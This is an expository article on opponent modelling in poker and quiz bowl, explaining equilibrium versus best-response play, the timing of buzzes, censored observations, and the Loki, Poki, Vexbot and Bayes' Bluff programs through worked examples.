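# Opponent modelling in games with hidden information, and how it is used to decide when to act

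## Hidden information, timing, and why a rival's habits matter

Opponent modelling is the practice of learning how a rival behaves from its past play and using that knowledge to choose one's own actions. It matters most in what game theorists call imperfect-information games, where a player cannot see everything relevant to the outcome. A poker player bets without seeing the other hand, and a quiz player decides whether to interrupt a question without knowing if the other team is about to do so. Chess is not an imperfect-information game, since both players see the whole board.

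The hard choices in these games tend to be commitment decisions, in which a player either takes an irreversible action now or waits for more information. A quiz player cannot take back a buzz. A poker player who folds is out of the hand, while one who calls pays to see the next card and the rival's next move. How long a player can safely wait depends on what the rival is about to do, and often the only evidence of that is what the rival did before.

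### The terms

A strategy is a rule giving the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish from others. A player who holds a king, for example, cannot tell whether the rival has a queen or a jack, so the strategy must prescribe the same probabilities in both cases. Game theorists call a group of positions that look alike to the player an information set. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) describes an information set in poker as the betting so far, the public cards and the player's own cards.

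A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, every equilibrium gives a player the same average result, and that number is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value against any rival, including one who knows the strategy in full. A best response, by contrast, is the strategy that earns the most against one given rival strategy. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, write these ideas compactly. Let u(s, t) be the average winnings of a player who uses strategy s against a rival who uses t, and let v be the value of the game to that player. Then

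best response to t = the s that makes u(s, t) largest

exploitability of s = the largest v − u(s, t) that any rival strategy t can bring about

A strategy's exploitability is the amount beyond the game's value that a rival who knew the strategy perfectly could win against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

An opponent model is any learned description of how a rival behaves. It can range from a single frequency ("folds to 60% of bets") to a whole strategy, and it can also be a guess at the rival's cards, a label for its type of play, or a vector of numbers inside a neural network. Explicit modelling means predicting something definite about the rival, such as its next action or hidden cards, and then choosing a response. For example, a quiz team is modelling explicitly when it estimates how often the other side buzzes in the first half of a question. Implicit modelling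 means learning or selecting a good response without stating a prediction about the rival, as when the team tries buzzing early and buzzing late against that side and keeps whichever scores better.

*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) describes the drawbacks of both explicit and implicit modelling in poker. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, and a single hand passes through only a few of them. A general explicit model has at least one number to learn for each, so it needs either a great deal of prior knowledge or more hands than anyone will ever play. Even with a good model, computing a response that tolerates errors in it takes too long during a match. An implicit modeller who keeps a short list of responses prepared beforehand has only one number to learn per response, however complicated the rival. But someone has to choose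 a good list before the match, because the player cannot use any response outside it.

Much of this work assumes a stationary opponent, a rival whose strategy does not change. Southey and colleagues make this assumption while calling it unrealistic. People adapt, and a person who notices that a computer is weak on some subject will start to exploit that weakness.

### Four games

Kuhn poker is the smallest game that still has bluffing. The deck holds a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put $1 into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays out of play. The first player may bet $1 or check, which means passing without a bet. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet must either call by matching it or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the players reveal their cards in a showdown and the higher card wins the pot. If someone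 folds, the cards stay hidden. When both players play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand, so moving first is a slight disadvantage.

Southey and colleagues built Leduc hold'em as a more complex game than this one. It uses six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round follows. A raise is 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round. A private card that matches the rank of the shared card wins the showdown. Otherwise, the higher private card wins. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses, so researchers keep returning to it.

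In Texas hold'em, the poker game people play in casinos, each player gets two private cards from a full deck. The dealer then turns up shared cards in three steps (three cards, then one, then one more), with a round of betting before the first step and after each step. Whoever makes the best five-card hand from private and shared cards wins at showdown. Betting starts from two forced bets, the small blind and the larger big blind. In the two-player limit version, with blinds of 5 and 10 units, a raise is always 10 units in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to everything they have. Performance is usually measured in big blinds per hand, which is average winnings per hand divided by the size of the big blind. A player in the two-player game who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, a useful baseline for reading results.

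Quiz bowl is a trivia contest between two teams. A moderator reads a question, called a tossup, and any player may interrupt by buzzing. Writers order the clues from obscure to obvious. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question that opens with an anecdote about an opera's librettist and ends by asking for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Nearly everyone can answer by the last sentence, so the teams compete to answer first.

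The scoring makes it risky to buzz early. Under the *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), a correct answer earns 10 points. The first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses 5 points and cannot answer that question again, and the moderator reads the rest to the other team alone. If that team also interrupts with a wrong answer, it loses nothing. The Academic Competition Federation (ACF, 2024) has the same penalty and states that a wrong answer after the last word loses no points. A team that answers a tossup correctly also gets a bonus question worth up to 30 points, and NAQT awards 15 points instead of 10 for a correct buzz before a marked point in the text. PACE's *Concise Rules of Tossup/Bonus Quizbowl* describe the 5-point penalty as common to many formats but absent from PACE's own.

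### What equilibrium play leaves behind, and what a wrong model costs

One decision in Kuhn poker is enough to see both sides. Suppose the first player holds the jack, the worst card. Checking loses the $1 ante whatever happens, since the jack never wins a showdown and has no business calling a bet. Betting is a bluff. Half the time the rival has the king and calls, for a loss of $2. Half the time the rival has the queen. Say the rival calls with it with probability c, so that the bluffer loses $2 with probability c and wins $1 otherwise. The average result of the bluff is

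½(−2) + ½[−2c + (1 − c)] = −0.5 − 1.5c

This equals −1, the same as checking, when c is one third. An equilibrium rival calls with the queen that often, so the first player gains nothing by bluffing more or less. Against a timid rival who never calls with the queen, a bluff loses only $0.50 on average, and the best response is to bluff with every jack. An equilibrium first player bluffs with at most a third of its jacks, so it gains at most a third of the $0.50 per jack available from bluffing and gives up the rest. But if the rival thought to be timid actually calls every time, the constant bluffer loses $2 on each jack, where checking would have lost $1. The equilibrium player's occasional bluffs also fail, but its kings win more from the same loose calls, and averaged over all deals it does no worse than the game's value.

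In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) measured the gap over the whole of Kuhn poker. He drew 100 rivals at random and calculated what the first player could earn against each. The best response earned $0.576 per hand on average. The best equilibrium strategy earned $0.173, even though he used knowledge of each rival to choose it from the first player's infinitely many equilibrium strategies. Both numbers are well above the game's value to the first player, −$0.056, so equilibrium play does profit from a rival's mistakes, but only incidentally. Random rivals play worse than most real ones, so the gap against a competent player would be smaller.

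Southey and colleagues call the equilibrium solution a "pessimistic viewpoint" because it prepares for a perfect rival, which players seldom face. A tournament that Johanson and colleagues ran in limit hold'em shows the risk of relying on a model of the rival instead. They watched seven poker programs each play, typically for 5 million hands, against a trivial player that called and raised at random. They built a model of each program from the action counts, assuming the program would call in situations that never came up, and computed a best response to the model in a simplified version of the game. Then they played every response against every program, along with a near-equilibrium player called CFR5. The table shows some of the results.

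| Winnings in big blinds per hand | against PsOpti4 | against A60 | against A80 | average over eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | +0.137 | −0.227 | −0.231 | −0.129 |
| Response to A60 | −0.442 | +2.170 | −0.701 | −0.142 |
| Response to A80 | −0.312 | −0.557 | +1.048 | −0.148 |
| CFR5 (near equilibrium) | +0.036 | +0.093 | +0.041 | +0.056 |

Each response wins heavily against the program it was designed to beat. A60, a failed experiment, plays so badly that it can lose over 2 big blinds per hand, yet it beat every response computed for a different program. CFR5 lost to no opponent but won little. Even a small error in the model reduces winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the response to S1399 won only 0.075 from S1239, while the response to S1239 itself won 0.106. These models were built from millions of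 hands, whereas a match against a person lasts a few hundred at most, as Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*.

Rivals who make small errors throughout their strategy may be harder to handle than rivals who make one large error. Li and Huang (2026) tested such opponents in Leduc hold'em in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Against one of them, a player that immediately played the best response to a cautious statistical model lost 0.66 chips per hand. The player had found a real deviation, but it based its whole strategy on that deviation while most of the rival's strategy was still unknown.

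In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) score a model by its regret, the winnings a player gives up by best-responding to the model instead of to the rival's true strategy. They divide this by the regret of a player who assumes that the rival acts uniformly at random, so a score of 1 means the model was no more useful than that assumption. In online play of Leduc poker, against rivals that no blend of the known strategies in their library could reproduce, their best method averaged 0.49. Several others, including their own library-based method, scored between 1.6 and 3.9, which is worse than assuming random play. Later methods accept that the model may be wrong and limit how much the player relies on it.

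### Buzz now or wait?

In quiz bowl, a rival's habits directly affect when a player should commit to an answer. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the game as a choice, repeated at every word, between buzzing with the current best guess and waiting for one more word. The player does not know when the opponent will answer or whether the next clues will help. The arithmetic below illustrates this choice using the scoring rules and is not a published result. It covers a single moment, with one more clue to come, and counts point differences, so a rival gaining 10 points is as bad as the player losing 10.

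Suppose the team buzzes now and is right with probability p. A right answer gains 10. A wrong one costs 5, and the rival then hears the rest of the question at leisure and answers correctly with probability R, which costs another 10. So

value of buzzing = 10p − (1 − p)(5 + 10R)

If the team waits, the rival buzzes first with probability h. The rival is right with probability r, and then the team is 10 points down. If the rival is wrong, the team gains the 5 points that the rival loses, hears the question out, and answers correctly at the end with probability E. With probability 1 − h the rival stays silent, and the team buzzes after the new clue with a better chance p′ of being right. Hence

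value of waiting = h[−10r + (1 − r)(5 + 10E)] + (1 − h)[10p′ − (1 − p′)(5 + 10R)]

Some plausible values are p = 0.6 now, p′ = 0.8 after the clue, a rival who is right 80% of the time when it interrupts, and a 90% chance for either side of answering correctly once the question is finished (R = E = 0.9). Buzzing now is then worth 6 − 0.4 × 14 = 0.4 points. Waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × 14 = 5.2 if the rival stays silent and −8 + 0.2 × 14 = −5.2 if the rival buzzes first. The expected value of waiting is therefore 5.2(1 − 2h), which is higher than 0.4 when h is below about 0.46.

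The right action depends on how fast the rival is, even when the team's own knowledge is the same. Against a slow rival (h = 0.1), waiting is worth 4.16 points, ten times as much as buzzing. Against a fast one (h = 0.6), waiting is worth −1.04 points, so the team should buzz with its 60% guess.

The threshold also depends heavily on the rival's accuracy, r. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the average player on a practice site buzzed with 65% of the question shown and was right about 60% of the time. At r = 0.6, the threshold for h rises from 0.46 to 0.86. It is better to let such a player go first, because they will often answer wrongly, conceding 5 points and the chance to answer unopposed. If the rival's accuracy is below about 57%, waiting is better however fast they are.

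The threshold also depends on the scoring rules. Without the 5-point penalty, as at PACE events, the threshold in the original example falls to 0.31, because neither team loses points for a wrong guess. Counting the bonus also lowers it. If each team expects 15 points from a bonus, a tossup is worth 25 and the threshold is 0.36. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting a second time, and NAQT's extra 5 points for early answers would favour answering sooner.

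The team also has to estimate h. Suppose it has watched this rival through 10 comparable stretches of question and the rival buzzed during 3 of them, which gives an estimate of 0.3. With only 10 observations, this estimate is very uncertain. If every value of h was equally likely beforehand, the 95% range runs from about 0.11 to 0.61, which includes the threshold of 0.46. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that h is above the threshold and that waiting is the wrong choice.

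The team can still make a single decision, because the value of waiting is linear in h. If it only wants the most points on average, it can use the mean of its beliefs about h, here one third. Waiting is then worth 1.73 points, so it should wait, though if the true h is 0.6 it loses 1.44 points each time it waits. Thirty buzzes in 100 stretches would narrow the range for h to about 0.22 to 0.40, which is enough to settle whether to wait. An ACF match has twenty tossups, so collecting 100 stretches would take at least five matches against the same team, and more if some questions don't supply a comparable stretch. Some probably don't, because a team that buzzes early on opera may not do so on chemistry, and splitting the record by subject leaves even fewer cases in each part.

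### What a player never gets to see

All this assumes that the team can see what the rival does in each stretch, which it often cannot. When a team buzzes first and answers correctly, the question ends, and nobody learns when the rival would have buzzed. The record shows only that the rival had not buzzed by that word. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that it gives only a lower limit for the waiting time.

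Mishandling these cases distorts h in a predictable direction. In a hypothetical set of 20 questions, the rival buzzes in on 2 during the first half of the stretch. The team then buzzes in on 8, leaving 10 still running, and the rival buzzes in on 2 of those during the second half. Treating the 8 cut-off questions as silence gives h = 4/20 = 0.20, and throwing them out gives 4/12 = 0.33. A better method divides the rival's buzzes in each half by the number of questions still running when that half began, which gives 2/20 and then 2/10. The chance of silence through both halves is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so h is 0.28.

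Even the figure of 0.28 is accurate only if the questions the team cut short were otherwise like the rest, and they probably were not. Teams buzz early on easy questions, and questions that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other, so the rival may well have been about to buzz on those questions, in which case 0.28 is too low.

Rodriguez and colleagues faced a related gap in a collection of 3.9 million records of people playing quiz bowl online. To test a machine against a person in the records, they replay the question and see which of the two buzzes first. This fails when the machine buzzes first and is wrong, because in a real match the person would then hear the rest of the question, and the record does not show what they would have answered. The researchers assume the answer would have been correct, because skilled players almost always know it by then. In the formula above,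 this sets R to 1, which raises the threshold only from 0.46 to 0.49. The assumption looks harmless for good players, but it is harsher on a machine that faces weak ones, because it scores every early mistake as if the opponent then answered correctly.

In poker, the rival's cards are hidden. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker wants to estimate c, how often the rival calls with a queen, by betting with its kings and recording the cards the rival shows. It sees a queen only when the rival calls, because a folded queen stays face down. A tally of the revealed cards would therefore put c at 1 for any rival who ever calls with a queen. The first player can correct the estimate because it knows the deck. When it holds the king, the rival has the queen half the time, so the rival held a queen in about 50 of every 100 such bets. If 10 of those queens appeared at showdown, the rival must have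 folded the other 40 or so, and c is about 0.2. That is below one third, so bluffing with the jack is worthwhile.

In Texas hold'em, the same correction has to cover every pair of cards the rival could have held, weighting each pair by how likely the rival was to play it that way, which is what the player is trying to learn.

Some uncertainty of this kind is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues call two rival strategies observationally equivalent if no way of playing against them would produce different observations. Since a player at least sees its own winnings, two such strategies must give it the same winnings however it plays, so a best response to one is also a best response to the other.

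The costly kind arises when the player's own choices keep it from seeing available evidence. Ganzfried notes that best-responding to the current model does not by itself guarantee the observations needed to correct it. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player believes, rightly, that the rival bets after every check, and believes, wrongly, that the rival always calls a bet with the queen. Given these beliefs, the first player should check every hand, letting the rival bet into its kings and never bluffing with a jack. The rival then never faces a bet, so the first player never finds out that this rival would have folded every queen. It keeps losing a dollar with each jack, when a bluff would lose fifty cents on average.

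## How Loki and Poki inferred hidden cards from betting

A player who knows how someone bets with good and bad hands can infer their likely cards from a bet. Researchers at the University of Alberta built this reasoning into Loki, a program that plays limit Texas hold'em at tables of up to ten. An early version did well in online games until some opponents noticed patterns in its play and adjusted to exploit them. In response, Billings, Papp and colleagues gave Loki a model of each player at the table (*Opponent Modeling in Poker*, 1998). The group later rewrote the program as Poki. *The challenge of poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) describes Poki's design.

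### A weight for every pair of cards

After the flop, the first three shared cards, Loki can see five cards, which leaves 1,081 possible pairs in a rival's hand. Its basic measure, hand strength, is the share of those pairs that its own hand currently beats, with ties counting half. If Loki holds A♦ Q♣ and the flop is 3♥ 4♣ J♥, it beats 628 pairs, ties with 9 and loses to 444, so its hand strength is 0.585. Against several rivals, Loki raises this number to the power of the number of rivals, which gives 0.069 against five random hands.

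The cards still to come may improve a losing hand. Loki calls the chance of this the hand's potential, which is about 0.21 for the ace and queen, and combines the two numbers:

effective hand strength = hand strength + (1 − hand strength) × potential

Here that gives 0.585 + 0.415 × 0.21, or about 0.67.

Counting pairs this way wrongly assumes that the rival is equally likely to hold any of them. A jack and a four make two pair on this flop, but most players would have folded them before seeing it. So Loki keeps a table of weights for each rival, with one entry per pair, and adds up weights instead of counting pairs. The probability that the rival holds a given pair is that pair's weight divided by the total.

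The starting weights depend on how often the rival folds, calls and raises before the flop. If the rival calls with 30% of its hands, Loki assumes that these are roughly the best 30%, as ranked by a simulation of a million deals for each type of starting hand. A hand on the boundary gets a weight of 0.5. Clearly better hands get 1, clearly worse ones get 0.01, and hands in between get intermediate weights. No possible hand gets zero, because players sometimes hold unexpected cards.

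After the flop, Loki adjusts the weights at each action. It keeps separate counts of the rival's folds, calls and raises for each betting round and each price of staying in. From these frequencies it infers a threshold μ, the effective hand strength the rival typically needs for the action it just took, and a margin of uncertainty σ. It then multiplies the weight of each pair by

(effective hand strength − μ + σ) / 2σ, kept between 0.01 and 1

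Billings and colleagues give the example of an opponent who called before this flop and then bet, with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. The last column of the table below compares each two-card hand with Loki's ace and queen.

| Rival's cards | Weight before bet | Effective hand strength | Multiplier | Weight after bet | Against A♦ Q♣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J♣ 4♥ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | ahead |
| A♣ J♣ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ahead |
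| 5♥ 2♥ | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 | behind |
| 6♠ 5♠ | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.54 | behind |
| 5♠ 5♥ | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 | ahead |
| 5♠ 3♠ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | ahead |
| A♣ Q♦ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tied |
| 7♠ 5♠ | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | behind |
| Q♠ T♠ | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 | behind |

The queen and ten were a good starting hand but missed this flop, so the bet almost rules them out. The five and two of hearts are nearly worthless now, but they keep their full weight because many cards would turn them into a flush or straight. If these nine pairs were the only possibilities, Loki's ace and queen would have a hand strength of 0.52 using the weights before the bet and 0.35 using the weights after it.

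Under this rule, a very strong hand gets a multiplier of 1 whether the rival calls or raises, so a call does not make a pair of aces less likely. Poki fixes this by multiplying each hand's weight by the probability that the rival would have taken the observed action with those cards. *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) gives an example in which A♠ K♣ has a weight of 0.40 and Q♦ 2♦ has 0.20. Poki predicts that the rival would bet 30% of the time with the first hand and 90% with the second. After a bet the weights become 0.12 and 0.18, and after a check they become 0.28 and 0.02. This update is Bayes' rule without the final division that makes the probabilities add up to one.

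### The same raise from two rivals

A made-up example shows how the model changes a decision. Suppose a rival's hand is strong with probability 0.2, medium with probability 0.3 and weak with probability 0.5, and the rival then raises. A tight player raises mostly with good cards, while a loose one raises with almost anything.

| | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the raise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
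| Chance that the tight rival raises | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Belief after the tight rival raises | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the loose rival raises | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the loose rival raises | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

For the tight rival, multiplying the first two rows gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the third row.

Suppose the player's hand beats only weak hands, there are 4 chips in the pot, and calling costs 1 chip and ends the betting. A call breaks even if it wins 20% of the time. Against the tight rival it wins 17% of the time and loses 0.17 chips on average, so the player should fold. Against the loose rival it wins 42% of the time and earns 1.12 chips on average, so the player should call.

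A generic model uses the same probabilities for every opponent. Loki's is based on how Loki itself would play. In the example, a program using a generic model halfway between the two rivals would put the chance of a weak hand at 34% and call both rivals' raises, at a cost of 0.17 chips whenever the tight one raises. A generic model based on the tight rival would cost more, because the program would fold to both and give up 1.12 chips whenever the loose one raises.

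A specific model uses each player's own record. Loki starts with default frequencies and blends in its observations of the player until it has 20 for a given situation, then uses the observations alone (Papp, 1998). Twenty decisions would usually be enough to tell the two rivals in the example apart, since the tight one raises about 6 times in 20 and the loose one about 12.

But how often a player raises does not show which hands it raises with. A third rival might raise 30% of the time whatever its cards. It would raise as often as the tight rival, but its raises would reveal nothing about its cards, and calling one would earn 1.5 chips. Loki would treat the raises as coming from the best 30% of hands, and fold. The cards revealed at showdowns would show the difference, but Papp notes that Loki does not use them. Davidson, Billings and colleagues still list this as a weakness of Poki in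 *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker* (2000).

### From a hand estimate to a bet

Poki uses the weights to estimate how good its hand is, and a betting strategy turns that estimate into an action. *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker* (Billings, Peña and colleagues, 1999) introduced a strategy that assigns probabilities to folding, calling and raising. Poki computes these probabilities from its effective hand strength, the size of the pot and other features of the situation, then uses them to pick an action at random, which makes it harder to predict. Billings, a professional poker player, wrote the rules by hand from rough estimates of what each bet would return.

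The group also tried replacing the handwritten rules with simulation. This version deals each rival a hand according to the weights and plays out the rest of the betting twice, once after a call and once after a raise. It repeats this many times and chooses the action with the best average result, counting a fold as no further gain or loss. The results were mixed, and in the tougher online games the rule-based version won about 0.09 big blinds per hand while the simulation version only broke even. Billings reports that stronger opponents adapted quickly to the simulation version's more aggressive style.

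### Tests against copies and against people

The researchers first tested Loki's models by playing versions of Loki against each other. Two copies of each of five versions played 100,000 hands at a ten-player table. Three versions did no reweighting and differed in how tight or loose they were, one used the generic model, and one used specific models. The researchers dealt each set of cards ten times and rotated the players so that each one played every hand, which removes much of the luck. Both modelling versions soon pulled ahead, and the one with specific models did better. In another test, a single copy with specific models won about $5,000 over 100,000 hands against nine basic copies. With $2 small bets, that is 0.025 big blinds per hand.

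These conditions suited the models because the generic model describes Loki's own style, and all the opponents were variants of Loki that never changed how they played. Loki also won against people online, but in 1998 the group did not have enough hands to tell whether the modelling versions were winning more than the old one.

Davidson and colleagues then looked for better ways to predict a particular player's next action. They trained a small neural network for each of seven online players, using 19 facts about the situation, such as how many players were left and what the person had done last. On hands kept out of training, the networks predicted the next action correctly about 81% of the time on average, compared with 57% for Poki's existing frequency tables.

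Accuracy is a crude measure here because most actions are calls. The paper gives a full breakdown for one player, whose actions the network predicted correctly 86% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "call". The network almost never predicted a fold wrongly, but it missed 43% of the player's raises, predicting a call instead. That mistake can be expensive for someone deciding whether to put more money in.

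The networks ran offline, so the team used them to find information missing from the tables. The main omissions were the player's previous action and the amount that player last had to call. Adding both to the tables raised their accuracy to 72%. Poki then played on an internet server for play money, usually for at least 20,000 hands per version.

| Winnings in big blinds per hand | Entry-level game | Advanced game |
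|---|---|---|
| No opponent model | about 0 | not tested |
| Generic model | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Original specific models | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Improved specific models | +0.22 | +0.08 |

The improvement in the entry-level game is large. The advanced result includes a 6,000-hand losing streak, which the researchers attribute mainly to bad luck. They estimate that the win rate would be at least 0.12 without it. If one streak can change the result by 0.04, the gap between the generic and the original specific models could also be due to luck.

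Another possible explanation for the results in the advanced game is that the improved models drew firmer conclusions from each action, which made Poki easier to fool. A strong player could hold a very good hand, merely call, and raise only in a later round, after Poki had lowered its estimate of the player's hand. In many runs, Poki's winnings fell noticeably after about 5,000 hands, and Davidson and colleagues took this as a sign that regular players had adapted.

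### Vexbot's search

A player who can perfectly predict a rival's next action must still decide how to respond. If a rival will fold to 20% of raises, whether to raise depends on the pot, the cost of the raise and what happens in the other 80% of cases. Some later programs use implicit modelling instead, but Vexbot, which the Alberta group built for two-player limit hold'em, keeps the predictions and calculates the value of acting on them.

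Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006), in *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*, describe how it works. Vexbot goes through every way the rest of the hand could unfold. Wherever the rival has to act, it uses the frequencies with which this rival has folded, called and raised after the same betting. Wherever the hand ends in a showdown, it uses a record of how strong the rival's cards were when earlier hands ended that way. The value of a showdown is

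chance of winning × size of the pot − amount paid in

Vexbot works backwards from these endings, averaging over the opponent's actions and the cards to come. It can then take the action with the highest value, or mix its actions to be less predictable.

In the paper's example, the pot holds 4 big blinds in the last betting round, half of them Vexbot's. Vexbot bets 2 and the rival raises. In the past, 20% of the rival's raises in this situation were bluffs with hands from the bottom fifth of all possible hands, and the rest were made with good hands, between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Folding loses the 4 Vexbot has already paid in. Calling makes a pot of 12, of which Vexbot has paid 6. With a middling hand that beats only the bluffs, calling is worth 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6, which is still better than folding. With a hand at the 85th percentile, calling is worth +3.6 and raising again is worth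 +4.4. Against this rival, the model therefore has Vexbot fold hands below about the 17th percentile, call with hands from there up to the 80th, and raise with anything stronger.

Unlike Loki, Vexbot learns from showdowns. It records the revealed cards under the betting sequence that led to them. Folded hands do not distort this record, because both players' cards are visible at every showdown. However, the data is very sparse, because two-player limit hold'em has 6,561 betting sequences per seat that end in a showdown, and most of them occur rarely.

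Vexbot fills the gaps by borrowing from similar sequences. The coarsest useful grouping simply counts the raises by both players, which leaves nine groups. If Vexbot has 5 observations of the exact sequence, it might give them 23% of the weight and take the rest from broader groups. Billings and colleagues found that having more data often mattered more than having closely matched data. (Another way round the problem, Bayesian inference over whole strategies, lets each hand inform every decision at once.)

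Vexbot also discounts old observations. Poki averages recent play with everything before it, and Billings says it adjusts more slowly the more data it has on a player. Suppose a player has raised in 30% of 1,000 recorded decisions and then raises in 60% of the next 50. The overall average rises only to 31%. If each new observation instead reduces the weight of the older ones by 5%, a setting the Vexbot paper uses as an example, the estimate reaches about 49% after only 20 decisions at the new rate. But because this estimate relies mostly on recent decisions, it would typically vary by about 7 percentage points either way even if the player never changed.

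In matches of at least 40,000 hands, Vexbot beat all six programs it faced. It won 0.601 big blinds per hand from Poki, nearly as much as Poki would have lost by folding every hand. However, the group had designed Poki for ten-player games. Against Sparbot, the public version of the near-equilibrium program PsOpti4, Vexbot won only 0.052, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A later version of Vexbot won 0.145, about as much as Johanson and colleagues' response won after they computed it from millions of hands of PsOpti4's play, though Vexbot built its model during the match.

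Vexbot played too few hands against people to prove much. It lost 0.022 big blinds per hand to an expert over 3,739 hands and beat three intermediate players in matches of 773 to 1,507 hands. Its win rate rose noticeably after the first 200 to 400 hands, which Billings and colleagues attribute to the model taking effect. They wanted a program that could learn a person's habits in 100 hands or fewer. Against Sparbot, which never changed its strategy, Vexbot typically needed several thousand hands.

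## How Bayes' Bluff inferred a whole strategy from incomplete records

Vexbot keeps a separate record for each betting sequence and doesn't check that the records are consistent with each other. They can imply, for instance, that a rival always shows a winning hand after a certain bet, which no strategy could achieve with a fair deck. Southey and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Vexbot, avoided this by treating the rival's complete strategy as a single unknown. Their program starts with a probability for each strategy the rival might have. After each hand, it shifts probability towards the strategies that made the hand likely. Loki uses a similar method to infer the cards in a single hand.

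### The evidence in a showdown and in a fold

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker thinks the rival is either timid, calling a bet with the queen 10% of the time, or loose, calling 70% of the time. Both seem equally likely. The first player bets with a king. The rival has a queen or a jack with equal probability and always folds the jack, so if c is the chance of calling with the queen,

probability of a fold = ½ + ½(1 − c)

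probability of a call, which reveals the queen = ½c

A timid rival folds with probability 0.95, and a loose one with probability 0.65. After two folds, the chance that the rival is timid rises from 50% to 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.4225), or 68%. If the rival calls the next bet, that chance drops to 23%, because a loose rival is seven times as likely to call.

The general formula works the same way. For a hand that ends in a showdown, the program multiplies together the probabilities that a candidate strategy gives to each of the rival's actions with the cards it revealed. For a hand that ends in a fold, it does this for every pair of cards the rival could have held and adds up the results. The deal and the player's own actions also affect how likely the hand was, but they contribute the same factor for every candidate strategy, so they cancel out. Then

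belief in a strategy after the match so far ∝ belief before the match × the probability of each hand under that strategy, all multiplied together

Statisticians call the belief before the match the prior and the updated belief the posterior.

### Dirichlet priors, and why hidden cards break them

A real rival could call with the queen any percentage of the time, and its strategy has unknown probabilities like this at every information set. For Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues described each set of unknowns with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. It has one positive parameter α for each action, and the density at action probabilities x₁, x₂, x₃ is proportional to

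x₁^(α₁ − 1) × x₂^(α₂ − 1) × x₃^(α₃ − 1)

The average probability of an action is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Southey and colleagues set each parameter to 2, as if they had already seen the rival fold, call and raise once each. If the rival then folds once, calls three times and raises six times with known cards, the parameters become 3, 5 and 8. The estimated chance of a raise is then 8/16, or 50%, compared with 60% in the raw record.

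This prior treats almost any behaviour as possible, including very bad play. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) instead centred their prior on an equilibrium strategy, which assumes, in effect, that the rival is competent until its play suggests otherwise.

If the player sees the rival's cards, updating only requires counting. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small game to show what happens when the player doesn't see them. The rival gets a king or a jack with equal probability and bets $10 or $1. The player always has a queen and must call or fold. With a king, the prior's parameters are 10 for a big bet and 3 for a small one. With a jack, they are 4 for a big bet and 9 for a small one, so the estimated chance of a big bet with a jack is 4/13, or 0.308.

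Suppose the rival now bets big, and the player never sees the card. Under the prior, the card is a jack with probability 4/14. If it was a jack, the estimate should rise to 5/14, or 0.357. If it was a king, the estimate should stay at 0.308. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a new estimate of 0.322.

The new belief is a blend of two Dirichlet distributions, one for each card, and the next hidden bet splits both again. In a game with two cards, many of the resulting pieces are the same and can be grouped together. In Texas hold'em, however, when an opponent folds after the last shared card, they could have held any of 990 pairs. Three such hands produce about 970 million combinations.

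### Three responses from a thousand samples

Southey and colleagues handled this by sampling. Before each match, the program draws 1,000 complete strategies at random from the prior. It scores each strategy by how probable the record would be if the opponent were playing it, and after each new hand it updates each score with a single multiplication. The paper compares three ways of using these scores.

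- Bayesian best response plays the strategy that earns the most on average over all the samples, weighted by their scores.
- Maximum a posteriori response finds the sample with the highest score and plays the best response to it.
- Thompson's response picks one sample at random, with probability proportional to its score, and plays the best response to that for the whole hand.

Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy earns the same on average against a range of possible rivals as against the single strategy that is their mean, so the Bayesian best response only needs the mean. (The quiz team could use its mean estimate of h for the same reason.)

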